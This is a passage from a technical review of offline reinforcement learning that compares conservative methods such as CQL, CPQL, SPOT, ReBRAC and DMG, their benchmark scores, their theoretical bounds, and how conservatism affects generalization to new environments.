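With a fixed dataset and no penalty, repeated updates converge to the value of a mixture that acts like the behavior policy with probability λ and like the learned policy otherwise. The target therefore works as an implicit constraint, which can be too strict. In the earlier example, stopping in state A earns 0.5. Continuing to state B earns 1 if the agent takes the right action there, which the behavior policy does only 10% of the time. Under the mixture, continuing is worth 1 − 0.9λ, so if λ is above about 0.56, the learned policy stops in A and gives up half the possible return. Kim and Oh acknowledge that ordinary one-step targets can be better on low-quality data.

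The longer target does not replace the penalty. On medium-replay Hopper data with λ = 0.7, the method scored 45.3 without the penalty and 102.5 with α = 1. On medium Walker2d data, it scored −0.2 without the penalty and 79.4 with it. The effect of λ is clearest on the Walker2d data that Kim and Oh collected themselves, where raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 with α fixed at 5 increased CPQL's score from 63.5 to 81.3.

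### What the bound says about α

Kim and Oh also bound the gap between the optimal policy π\* and the mixture policy. Without the terms for sampling error, the gap is at most

2λ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · E[ TV(π\*, π_β) ] + 2α(1 − λ) / (1 − γ) · E[ TV(π\*, π̂) · ( ξ + γ / (1 − γ) · D ) ]

R_max is the largest reward and π̂ is the learned policy. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. D is the divergence from the behavior policy in CQL's objective, and ξ is the sum over actions of (π\* + π̂) / π_β.

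The first term is the performance loss from relying on the behavior policy. It grows with λ and vanishes if the data come from an optimal policy. The second is the performance loss from the penalty, and it contains α as a factor. Both ξ and D divide by the behavior policy's probabilities, so they can grow without limit when the optimal or learned policy favors rare actions. A larger λ reduces the weight on the second term. The bound therefore suggests a high λ for good data and a lower one for poor data.

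The bound is too loose to predict the size of the loss. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, λ = 0.1 and an average total variation distance of 0.5, the first term alone is 1,000, ten times the largest possible return.

The theory also doesn't explain why a small α works. Another of Kim and Oh's theorems gives an α large enough to guarantee that CPQL does not overestimate the mixture policy's value. With everything else fixed, this α is proportional to 1 / ((1 − γλ)(1 − λ)), so with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.7 it is about 11 times larger than for CQL. Because the theorem is a worst-case guarantee, a much smaller α may work in practice, but the support for using a smaller α comes from the reduced bootstrapping error and from experiments.

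One of those experiments varied α on Walker2d. CQL's score changed sharply with α, while CPQL scored higher, changed less and still did well at small values of α. Walker2d may be a favorable case for CPQL. The best values of λ there were between 0.5 and 0.99, so the targets relied heavily on the logged runs. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the best λ was 0.3 or less for eight of the ten datasets, and the best α ranged from 0.1 to 10. Users therefore can't assume that CPQL will be as insensitive to α on a new problem.

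### Total scores

Kim and Oh report scores for most of these methods after a million training steps. The table shows the total normalized scores for the running robots and the ant mazes.

| Method | Running robots (15 datasets) | Ant mazes (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 1010.2 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 1033.1 | 378.0 |
| MCQ | 1188.4 | 278.3 |
| EPQ | 1193.7 | 326.2 |
| CPQL | 1252.1 | 397.6 |

On the running robots, MCQ and EPQ score about 12 points more per dataset than CQL, and CPQL scores about 16 more. The gains are less consistent in the mazes. CPQL leads IQL by 3 points per dataset, mostly because of the two smallest mazes. On the other four, its average lead is 1 point, which is less than the variation between runs on the large mazes.

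PARS is not in Kim and Oh's comparison. Without the three pure expert datasets, PARS and CPQL both average 77.3 on the other 12 running-robot datasets. PARS's total for the same six mazes is 534.9, far above CPQL's, but it used a later release of the maze data.

### Why MCQ may fall behind in the mazes

MCQ beats CQL by 178 points on the running robots but trails it by 25 in the mazes. The deficit comes from the four larger mazes, which have longer routes. MCQ totals 100.0 there to CQL's 145.6, though it leads 178.3 to 158.0 on the two smallest mazes.

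One possible explanation is that MCQ leaves too small a gap between the values of seen and unseen actions. Mazes give a reward only at the goal, so the values of different actions are almost equal far from it. MCQ gives an unseen action nearly the same value as the best seen one, so a small network error could make the policy choose it. On a long route, the policy has hundreds of chances to make this mistake. CQL's harsher penalty creates a wider gap. The running robots receive a reward at every step, so the values of their actions may be easier to tell apart.

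The generative model may also be a cause. Lyu and colleagues warn that it may fit poorly when the data contain several distinct behaviors, and the maze data contain runs toward many destinations. The model could then propose unsupported actions, whose unreliable values would enter the targets. Both explanations are conjectures. Measuring the gap between the values MCQ's critic assigns to seen and unseen actions, and how well its generative model fits the data, would help test them.

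How far MCQ trails CQL on the mazes is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues tested MCQ mainly on the running robots, and Kim and Oh took its maze scores from Yeom and colleagues. The PARS paper instead lists a total of 27.5 for MCQ on the same six mazes, with zero on five of them. MCQ trails CQL in both sources, but the tenfold difference between its two totals suggests that the tuning or the data release had a large effect.

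### Extra components and extra tuning

MCQ builds on SAC, EPQ and CPQL build on CQL, and PARS builds on TD3+BC. Each adds something the user has to train or tune. The times are for a thousand training steps, relative to CQL.

| Method | Main additions | Settings tuned | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ | Generative model of the logged actions | Weight λ | 35% |
| EPQ | Model of the behavior policy, weights based on similar logged states | Threshold and three settings for the weights; sometimes α | 27% |
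| CPQL | Multi-step target | α and λ | 4% |
| PARS | Several critics, penalty on impossible actions | About ten combinations, including the cloning weight | – |

CPQL is the fastest of the three methods with measured times, and it needs no extra network. But Kim and Oh tuned α and λ separately for each dataset. A user who can't test policies in the environment would have to guess these values and would probably get a smaller gain.

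Every comparison comes from researchers presenting one of the methods, and their own method came out ahead overall. A method's rank can also depend on who runs it and for how long. Yeom and colleagues report 426.1 for EPQ in the mazes after 3 million training steps, which would put it above CPQL, but Kim and Oh got 326.2 when they ran the official code for 1 million steps. On the simulated hand, EPQ totaled 221.8 after 300,000 steps in the original paper but 128.7 after 1 million in the rerun. Training length may not be the only cause of these differences.

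CPQL's lead over CQL on the running robots also reflects unequal tuning, and part of it appears to come from a smaller α. Isolating the benefit of the new target would require tuning CQL's α over the same range as CPQL's, with the same code and training length.

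## Which changes to the policy side reduce it?

A policy can lose return even when its critic is accurate, as TD3+BC did in the continuous version of the two-action example. Several methods leave the critic's objective mostly unchanged and change the policy's constraint or how the policy uses the critic.

### A reference that moves with the policy

TD3+BC holds the policy near the logged actions for the whole of training. *SelfBC* replaces the logged action in the cloning term with the action of a *reference policy*, so that the policy maximizes

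λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_ref(s))²

The reference is a slow running average of the policy. After each policy update, the reference's weights move a tiny fraction of the way toward the policy's current weights.

In the two-action example at α = 1, the policy settles 0.24 above the reference action that the cloning term pulls it toward. In TD3+BC, that reference is always the average logged action, 0.1, so the policy stops at 0.34. If the reference were instead moved to the policy's current action each time the policy settled, the policy would continue to 0.58, then 0.81, then 1. The penalty would then slow the policy's move away from the data without limiting how far it goes.

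Letting the reference policy move away from the behavior policy helps while the critic is right, but removes a safeguard when it is wrong. In the *SelfBC* experiments, a faster-moving reference made the policy move away from the data faster, and the score fell once the distance became too large. The reference's speed and the length of training therefore partly determine how conservative the policy is, as the conservatism coefficient does. *SelfBC* also derives a lower bound on the improvement from one reference to the next, but one of the terms subtracted in that bound grows as the reference moves away from the behavior policy.

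The reference policy can't start from random weights, which contain no information about the data, so training begins with a policy from a variant of TD3+BC. On D4RL's six medium and medium-replay datasets, *SelfBC* averages 83.2, compared with 63.1 for TD3+BC and 79.4 for ReBRAC. The two Hopper datasets account for about 70% of the gain over TD3+BC. On the six expert and medium-expert datasets, the gain is only about 3 points. Those results also use an α of 1 instead of 2.5, so a user would have to know roughly how good the data are to choose α.

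The starting policy also affects performance. On medium Walker2d data, the score was 85.7 with a standard deviation of 17.9 across runs. It rose to 99.1 when every run started from the same hand-picked policy, but picking it requires a simulator. Training five copies that share the average of their reference actions gave a score of 100.0 without a hand-picked starting policy.

### Separate penalties and a steadier critic

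ReBRAC keeps the data as its anchor. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train its policy to maximize Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)², much like TD3+BC, and its critic toward

r + γ · ( Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)² )

where a′ is the policy's next action and â′ the next logged one. With two weights, a user can loosen the policy while keeping the critic's targets strict, or the reverse. On top of its deeper networks, larger batches and layer normalization, ReBRAC raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 in the ant mazes.

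Tarasov and colleagues removed these changes one at a time. The table gives average normalized scores over 36 D4RL datasets.

| Version | Running robots | Ant mazes | Simulated hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| One shared penalty weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No policy penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
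| No layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| No extra layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| TD3+BC, tuned α | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| TD3+BC, default α | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |

Default TD3+BC trails ReBRAC by 20 points. Tuning α recovers 6 of them, and most of the rest seems to come from the networks and the training settings. Separating the penalties, the change most directly about conservatism, adds less than a point. In the ant mazes, returning to a discount factor of 0.99 cuts ReBRAC's score from 75.3 to 21.0. No single change closes the gap; default TD3+BC with only layer normalization added, for example, averages 60.2.

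The policy penalty is still necessary. Layer normalization probably makes a mild penalty safer by limiting the critic's extrapolation. But if the version without layer normalization kept penalties that suited the full method, a stricter penalty might have recovered some of the lost performance.

ReBRAC's advantage over IQL also depends on how many policies a user can test. With one randomly chosen hyperparameter setting, ReBRAC averages 67.9 on the ant mazes, compared with 29.8 for IQL, but it trails IQL by 3 points on the running-robot tasks and by 9 on the robot-hand tasks. It leads on all three groups of tasks once a user can test more than two policies.

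### Limiting which actions the policy may take

A *support constraint* lets the policy choose freely among all actions whose probability under the behavior policy exceeds a threshold ε. In the two-action example with ε = 0.05, both actions qualify, so the policy always takes the better one and earns 1.5, even though that action makes up only 10% of the log. With ε = 0.2, only the common action qualifies, and the policy earns 1.0.

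Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built SPOT on this idea. Enforcing a threshold in every state is impractical, so they limit only the average log-probability of the policy's actions and turn that limit into a penalty. The policy maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log π_β(π(s)|s)

The approximation brings back some preference for common actions, which is why SPOT missed the rare correct moves in the grid experiment by Gao, Guo and colleagues. In the two-action example, SPOT's loss is all or nothing, whereas CQL's grows gradually.

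SPOT estimates π_β with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative network that can represent several separate clusters of actions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a cloned policy whose action distribution has a single peak, scores dropped, especially on the medium-expert and ant maze data, which mix several behaviors.

"Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares methods at equal strictness to separate the effect of a constraint's form from the effect of its strength. The paper trains behavior cloning, BCQ, BEAR, PLAS, TD3+BC and SPOT at a range of strengths and measures how improbable the least typical 5% of each policy's actions are under the behavior policy. At each level of improbability, SPOT matched or beat the others. The measure may slightly favor SPOT, because SPOT trains on the same kind of probability estimate.

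SPOT scores an average of 13 points higher than TD3+BC on medium data and 19 points higher on medium-replay data, but no higher on medium-expert data. Its total on the six ant mazes is 359.6, compared with 120.2 for TD3+BC and 392.4 for IQL. Wu and colleagues tuned λ by running policies in the simulator, while the other methods' running-robot scores came from an earlier paper, so tuning may explain part of the gains.

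### Limiting how often the policy departs

A penalty applies in every state, including those where a departure would gain nothing. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) proposes BCOL, which gives the policy a fixed number of departures per run and plans where to spend them. The critic takes the remaining budget b as an extra input, and its target is

r + γ · max{ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, b − 1), average over a′ from π_β of Q(s′, a′, b) }

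The first option departs from the behavior policy in the next state and uses one unit of the budget, while the second follows the behavior policy and saves that unit. When the policy runs, it makes the same comparison at every step, and once the budget reaches zero it can only follow a clone of the behavior policy.

In the earlier example, stopping in state A earns 0.5, and continuing leads to state B, where 10% of the logged actions earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Suppose the behavior policy stops and continues equally often. With no departures from it, the expected return is 0.30. With one, the best plan is to follow the behavior policy in A and save the departure for B, which raises the expected return to 0.75. With two, the return is 1. A rare action counts as one departure, the same as a common one, so BCOL doesn't have the frequency penalty that blocks stitching.

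On the running robots, *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* scored about as well as IQL with only one departure from the behavior policy per run, and it beat most earlier methods with ten in 1,000 steps. The paper takes this as a sign that these datasets favor imitation. Planning when to depart mattered, since scores dropped when the policy departed at random steps, even if the critic had been trained with the limit on departures.

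The budget holds in every run, whereas a training penalty guarantees nothing about any single run. But the budget doesn't limit how bad a single departure can be, so a critic that badly overrates one action could waste the budget on it or cause a fall. The paper leaves open how a smaller budget would improve theoretical guarantees. It also suggests replacing the count with a measure of how far each decision departs from the behavior policy, but that would need well-calibrated probabilities.

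### How much of the critic reaches the policy

IQL's critic can be good even when the policy cloned from it is poor. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) tried to separate three possible causes of low return: an inaccurate critic, poor policy extraction, and a policy that fails in states missing from the data.

They used methods that finish training the critic before any policy exists, so the same critic could feed different extraction steps. Their critics were those of IQL, CRL and one-step policy improvement (labeled SARSA). The extraction steps were

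- *AWR* (advantage-weighted regression), the weighted cloning that IQL normally uses
- *DDPG+BC*, which follows the critic's slope toward higher values and adds a cloning term, as TD3+BC does
- *SfBC*, which samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value

For each combination they varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy independently. The bottleneck is whichever component's data raises return more. The experiment took 15,488 training runs across eight environments, with the extraction coefficient tuned for every combination of data sizes. The table averages over all data sizes, and scores are comparable only within an environment.

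| Environment | Critic | AWR | SfBC | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploration data | IQL | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Walker, exploration data | SARSA | 94 | 125 | 193 |
| Cheetah, exploration data | IQL | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| Cheetah, exploration data | SARSA | 78 | 89 | 131 |
| Large ant maze, many goals | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large ant maze, many goals | CRL | 37 | 51 | 58 |
| Large ant maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 24 | 17 |
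| Large ant maze, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm, camera images | IQL | 23 | 14 | 20 |

On the walker, changing the critic moved the DDPG+BC score by 2 points, while changing the extraction step roughly doubled the score. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 pairs of environment and critic. The one-goal ant maze, where rewards are rare and routes are long, is the clearest case of a critic bottleneck, because no extraction step performs well with the SARSA critic.

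In the goal-reaching maze, return with AWR depended heavily on how much data the policy was trained on, at every temperature. With DDPG+BC, a strict policy (one with a large weight on the cloning term) improved mostly with more policy data, and a loose one mostly with more critic data. An intermediate weight did well at every dataset size, even with 100,000 transitions.

Park and colleagues offer three explanations for AWR's weakness. First, AWR only reweights logged actions, so its policy stays within the range those actions span, while DDPG+BC can follow the critic slightly beyond it. Second, AWR's exponential weights shrink the effective dataset, since one transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of e². Third, the policy can therefore overfit to a few examples. On their smallest maze dataset, AWR's error on held-out data rose as its training error fell.

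The remaining explanation is that AWR's weights are always positive, so it never pushes the policy away from a bad action and only pulls it harder toward good ones. This works when good and bad actions compete in the same state, but in continuous tasks nearly every logged state is unique and has only one action. A large enough network can then reproduce every logged action regardless of its weight, which reduces AWR to behavior cloning.

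Their advice never to use AWR is too broad, because weighted cloning seems useful as a constraint, though wasteful as the only way to train the policy from the critic. Jackson and colleagues replaced ReBRAC's cloning term with AWR's weighted version and kept the term that follows the critic's gradient. In their tests with limited tuning, the combination, TD3-AWR, beat ReBRAC at every number of test episodes on six of nine datasets and lost at every number on one. It beat IQL at every number on seven.

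### States the data do not show

To examine the third possible cause, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy reached when it ran. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training online. During online training, the error in many tasks fell in the states the policy reached but stayed flat on both sets of logged states. The error in the reached states was also the best predictor of return. This suggests that the offline policy had already learned most of what it could about the logged states. However, distance from one expert can overstate the error when several actions are equally good.

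One remedy is broader data. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that collected the data, its actions got worse but the states became more varied, and return generally rose. Another remedy is to adjust the policy as it runs. Their simplest method, OPEX, shifts each action along the critic's slope, a ← a + β · (slope of Q at a). In the continuous two-action example, β = 1 moves TD3+BC's action from 0.34 to 0.84 and raises its return from 1.17 to 1.42. OPEX loosens the constraint without retraining, but a wrong slope would move actions in the wrong direction. OPEX and a variant that updates the policy's weights during the run beat IQL and SfBC in many tasks.

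### Choosing among cloned proposals

Lin and colleagues train a generative policy purely by behavior cloning, freeze it, and train a critic separately. When the policy runs, it samples N actions at each step, and the agent takes the one with the highest critic value. Because the critic isn't used to train the policy, its errors can't shift the policy toward overestimated actions during training. The critic only has to rank plausible actions correctly.

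They tested this on 30 goal-reaching tasks, five in each of six OGBench environments. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Environment | Cloning | IQL, joint training | IQL critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 25 | 31 | 34 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 7 | 19 | 50 |
| Ant soccer | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Cube Double | 6 | 67 | 79 |
| Scene (several objects) | 31 | 64 | 71 |
| 16-button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 |

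The average rises from 47.89% with joint training to 68.49%, and almost half of the gain comes from the puzzle. A plain Q-learning critic, which does nothing to suppress unfamiliar actions, also worked, averaging about 61%.

Letting the critic choose among the policy's proposed actions seems to matter more than freezing the policy. On the puzzle, the jointly trained policy succeeded 32.0% of the time with one action per step and 71.6% when the critic chose among four proposals. The frozen clone peaked at 78.2% with 16 proposals, but this further gain is smaller than the variation between runs. On Cube Double, picking at random among 32 cloned proposals did no better than taking one, so the improvement there comes from the critic's choice.

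The number of proposals, N, acts as a conservatism coefficient, with larger values being less strict. If a clone of the two-action log proposes the better action 10% of the time, an accurate critic can pick it 34% of the time with N = 4 and 97% with N = 32. But if 2% of the proposals are bad actions that the critic overrates, at least one of them appears 8% of the time with N = 4 and 48% with N = 32. On Cube Double, success rose from 5% with one proposal to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32.

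A user can change N without retraining anything, but still has to run the policy to find a good value. Lin and colleagues chose N for the IQL critic separately for each task, picking from six values between 1 and 32 by average success. The jointly trained baseline had one setting per environment, so some of the 20-point gain reflects tuning. On three of the five large ant maze tasks, the best N was 1, which switches the critic off.

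Lin and colleagues name proposal coverage as the main limitation, since the critic can't choose an action that the cloned policy never proposes. If the better action makes up 1% of the log, 32 proposals include it only about 27% of the time. In the large ant maze, CRL with its ordinary jointly trained policy reached 88%, while the best of Lin and colleagues' three selection variants reached 49%. The data evidently allowed much better performance, although CRL also uses a different critic, which Lin and colleagues didn't test with cloned proposals. Park and colleagues' results on exploration data also suggest that selection limits performance. With the same IQL critic on the walker, choosing among cloned actions scored 140, while following the critic's slope scored 191.

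## Does conservatism hurt generalization to new situations?

Almost every comparison so far tested a policy in the environment that produced its data. A delivery robot trained on logs from 200 buildings will also have to work in the next building, where every state is new. CQL's penalty acts only in logged states, so the critic's values there come entirely from the network's extrapolation. Park and colleagues found that offline policies often fail in states missing from the data, even in a familiar environment.

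Researchers use "generalization" to mean both judging unseen actions in familiar states and acting well in new environments. Results about unseen actions don't necessarily apply to new environments.

### Two hundred game levels

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) directly tested offline methods in new environments. The study used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games for which a program can always generate new levels. For each game, the researchers trained an agent online for 25 million steps on 200 levels, using the common algorithm PPO. They then recorded a million transitions from the trained agent on the same levels and trained the offline methods on this data. They used another 50 levels to choose settings and 100 more for the final test.

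Behavior cloning outperformed BCQ, CQL, IQL and the decision transformer on both the training levels and new levels. PPO did better than all of them, but it had 25 times as much experience, which it collected itself.

Cloning's lead on expert data is unsurprising. Mediratta and colleagues ran a more informative test on a mixture, half from the expert and half from an earlier version of the agent that earned half as much reward. When they trained and tested on a single level, the offline reinforcement-learning methods matched or beat cloning on most games, as they usually do. With 200 levels in the data, cloning again did better, even on the training levels.

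From training levels to new levels, the performance of conservative methods did not drop noticeably more than that of cloning, and on the mixed data the drop was about the same for every method. The conservative methods were already behind on the training levels, so their main difficulty seems to be learning from many levels at once.

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that offline reinforcement learning generalizes poorly because it avoids actions it did not see in training, and so uses poor policies in unfamiliar states. They did not test this explanation, and two of their results seem to count against it. Behavioral cloning is in effect the strictest policy constraint, yet it did best on new levels. They also tried CQL with the penalty weight α at 0.5, 1, 4 and 8, and 4 gave the best average over training and validation levels. If the penalty were the main problem, 0.5 should have done better.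 But they used one value for all 16 games and tried nothing below 0.5, so a milder penalty might still help on some games.

The variety of the data mattered far more than the amount. Increasing the number of levels from 200 to 100,000, while keeping the total at a million expert transitions, substantially raised return on new levels for every method, including the conservative ones. Increasing the data from 1 million to 10 million transitions on the same 200 levels helped only slightly.

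More varied behavior on the same levels did not help either. Trained on up to 10 million transitions sampled from throughout PPO's training, every method had a normalized score around zero or below, even on the training levels. Reinforcement learning does better than cloning on D4RL's replay data, which also come from an agent's training, but when data are spread over 200 levels, a critic may have fewer chances to compare actions in similar states.

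The same pattern appeared in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must buy a product that matches an instruction. After training on human demonstrations for 398 instructions, cloning scored higher than CQL and BCQ on both training and new instructions.

*Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL* (Lipinskas, 2024), a smaller study done as a bachelor's thesis, trained behavioral cloning and CQL on 40 layouts of a small four-room grid and found that they did about equally well on new layouts. Lipinskas tuned both methods on the training layouts because validation returns were too erratic, so the chosen settings may not generalize best. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the Procgen results.

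### The case for mild conservatism

Lyu and colleagues argue that harsh penalties damage a critic's ability to generalize, so conservatism should be no stronger than necessary. Their method, MCQ, values unseen actions just below the best action supported by the data. Mao, Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for trusting values close to the data in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

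When a network updates the value of a logged action a, the values of neighboring actions change too. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a small training step and a nearby action ã, the new value is approximately

Q(s, ã) + C₁ · ( y(s, ã) − Q(s, ã) + C₂ · distance between ã and a )

where y(s, ã) is the correct training target for the nearby action, C₁ lies between 0 and 1, and C₂ is bounded. If the distance is small, the value of ã moves almost as if the data had contained ã. The result assumes that values and the network's responses change smoothly from one action to the next.

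Their method, DMG, uses this in the critic's target:

r + γ · [ λ · (best value near the data) + (1 − λ) · (best value in the data) ]

In the first bootstrapping example, an untried action overestimated at 25 raised the target from 10 to 23.5. If that action is close enough to the data for DMG to include it, λ = 0.25 gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 10), or about 13.4. The error shrinks to a quarter, but DMG can still learn from a nearby action that really is better. A weighted cloning term also keeps the policy near good logged actions.

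Even if the critic generalizes badly, the overestimation is at most λ · ε · K · γ / (1 − γ), where ε is the allowed distance from logged actions and K is the maximum rate at which the critic's values change with the action. With ε · K = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 9.9 at λ = 1 and 2.5 at λ = 0.25.

DMG beat IQL by about 10 points per dataset on the 15 running-robot datasets (1182.8 in total) and by about 8 on the six ant mazes (439.4 in total). When Mao and colleagues added DMG to two other in-sample methods, XQL and SQL, both gained about 11 points on average on the three medium datasets. On medium-expert data, XQL gained about 3 points and SQL lost about 1. This fits the earlier finding that conservatism hurts performance most on mediocre data.

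Their tests also show that too little conservatism can hurt performance. As λ rose, the critic's value estimates grew and in some runs diverged, and return was highest at moderate settings of both λ and the cloning weight. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that DMG may be too conservative when a network suits a task so well that its value estimates are accurate for every action.

These experiments all ran in the environments that produced the data. They support treating nearby actions less conservatively there, but they don't show how a policy will perform in a new environment.

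### Symmetric and lopsided pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that in new environments the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount. They test this on a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, whose hand has to reach a fixed point. The shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around that point. Training uses four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and testing uses positions all around the circle. The task has a *symmetry*, meaning that rotating the whole scene changes neither the best torques nor the true action values.

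To isolate the effect of pessimism, they trained a network to reproduce ready-made pessimistic values for the states that an optimal policy visits at the training positions, rather than learning values from logged data. They measured pessimism by η, the largest amount by which any of these values falls below the true one.

If the pessimistic values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a sufficient margin, the network's policy is provably optimal at the new positions too, with high probability and however large η is.

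Their other theorem states that a pessimistic value function can fail in new environments while a far more pessimistic one succeeds, even though both are optimal in training. The proof uses a one-step task on a circle. One action ends the run and gives a reward of 1, and two others do nothing. With γ = 0.95, doing nothing has a value of 0.95, because the agent can still collect the reward on the next step.

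Suppose η is 1, and the pessimism lowers different waiting actions at each of four training positions:

| Position | Action that pays | First waiting action | Second waiting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The rewarded action has the highest value at all four positions, so the policy is optimal in training. But plotted against each other, the two waiting values at these positions form the corners of a square, and a smooth network tends to connect them along a circle. Halfway between 0° and 90° on this circle, the second waiting action has a value of about 1.16. This exceeds the rewarded action's value of 1, so the policy waits forever and gets no reward. Pessimism at the training positions has caused an overestimate between them.

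Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the arm task, with 50 runs per setting. For the symmetric version, they subtracted η from the value of every action except the best. For the asymmetric version, they lowered the values of two of the wrong actions by amounts that depended on the shoulder's position, in addition to a symmetric reduction of 0.01. The largest possible return is about 1.

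| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

With symmetric values, more pessimism improved generalization. The researchers took the best action from a trained agent and lowered only the values of the other actions, so raising η widened the best action's lead and left more room for network errors. In practice, the best action isn't known in advance. CQL lowers the values of whichever actions are rare in the data, and in the two-action example the rare action was the better one.

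With asymmetric values, return on new positions fell as η rose. At η = 10 the network also failed at the training positions, so poor generalization explains only part of that drop. The amount of pessimism mattered once the pattern was wrong, so users with uneven data they can't correct still have a reason to keep the penalty mild.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems assume that an optimal action still has the highest pessimistic value everywhere in training. This assumption rules out the usual performance loss from conservatism, so the theorems cover only additional losses in new environments.

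The proofs also assume infinitely wide networks, whose training outcome can be described exactly. The arm experiment used networks with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and its results agreed with the theory, but it covered only one small task. Exact symmetry is a harder condition to meet. Nobody knows of a transformation that turns one Procgen level into another, and Weltevrede and colleagues say their approach may be limited to tasks whose symmetries are known in advance.

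One step in the proofs also appears to fail when η, the amount subtracted from the values of wrong actions, is large. It assumes that pessimistic values, being lower than the true ones, are no larger in absolute value, but lowering a true value of 1 by 10 gives −9. The margin that the theorem requires would then grow with η, although the theorem treats it as independent of η. The claim may survive with an added condition on the network and the training positions, since subtracting η also widens the actual margin. The experiment supports the claim up to η = 10.

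Weltevrede and colleagues cite *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as another argument that pessimism can help in new environments. Its setting differs in that the agent always starts in the same state and cannot observe which environment it is in.

### Rotated copies of the data

In ordinary offline learning the data determine the pattern of the pessimism, and real logs are rarely symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues tried to impose the symmetry with *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the data. They recorded ten runs at a single shoulder position, from an expert, from a policy that acted at random 60% of the time, or five from each. They then trained IQL and CQL in several ways, including

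- on the original data alone
- on the original data plus copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees
- on the original data with a *consistency loss*, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy

The table gives the average return at new positions over 20 runs. For IQL, the augmentation applied only to the policy.

| Method and data | Original data | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
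|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, 60% random | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, 60% random | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Rotated copies roughly doubled return for both IQL and CQL. On imperfect data, the consistency loss added a lot for IQL but almost nothing for CQL. Its weight was tuned separately, whereas the runs with rotated copies reused settings tuned without augmentation, so the comparison slightly favors the consistency loss.

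Augmenting only IQL's critic did not help. IQL's policy is a separate network, and it still learned from unrotated states alone. Symmetric values, which the theorems concern, were therefore not enough. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, the policy's behavior in unfamiliar states limited performance.

These results are a good reason to build known symmetries into offline learning. They don't show whether the strength of conservatism matters, because Weltevrede and colleagues tuned each method's coefficient once per dataset and then held it fixed.

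### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary the strength and the pattern of conservatism separately, with a complete offline learner. Researchers could use the arm task and log two datasets at all four training positions, one with the same mixture of good and bad actions at every position and one with a mixture that differs between positions. They would train CQL on both datasets with α from 0 to 10, then measure return at the training positions and at new ones.

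The comparison should include only settings that do equally well at the training positions, so that ordinary over-conservatism doesn't distort it. If the strength of the conservatism itself harms generalization, return at new positions should fall as α rises, even on the evenly mixed data. If the pattern matters instead, return should stay level on those data and fall only on the uneven data.

Experiments on Procgen would show whether the answer holds where the symmetries are unknown. Some of that evidence may already exist, since Mediratta and colleagues ran CQL three times at each combination of settings in their search and measured return on both training and validation levels. Publishing those returns for each penalty weight α would show whether milder penalties narrowed the gap between training and validation returns.
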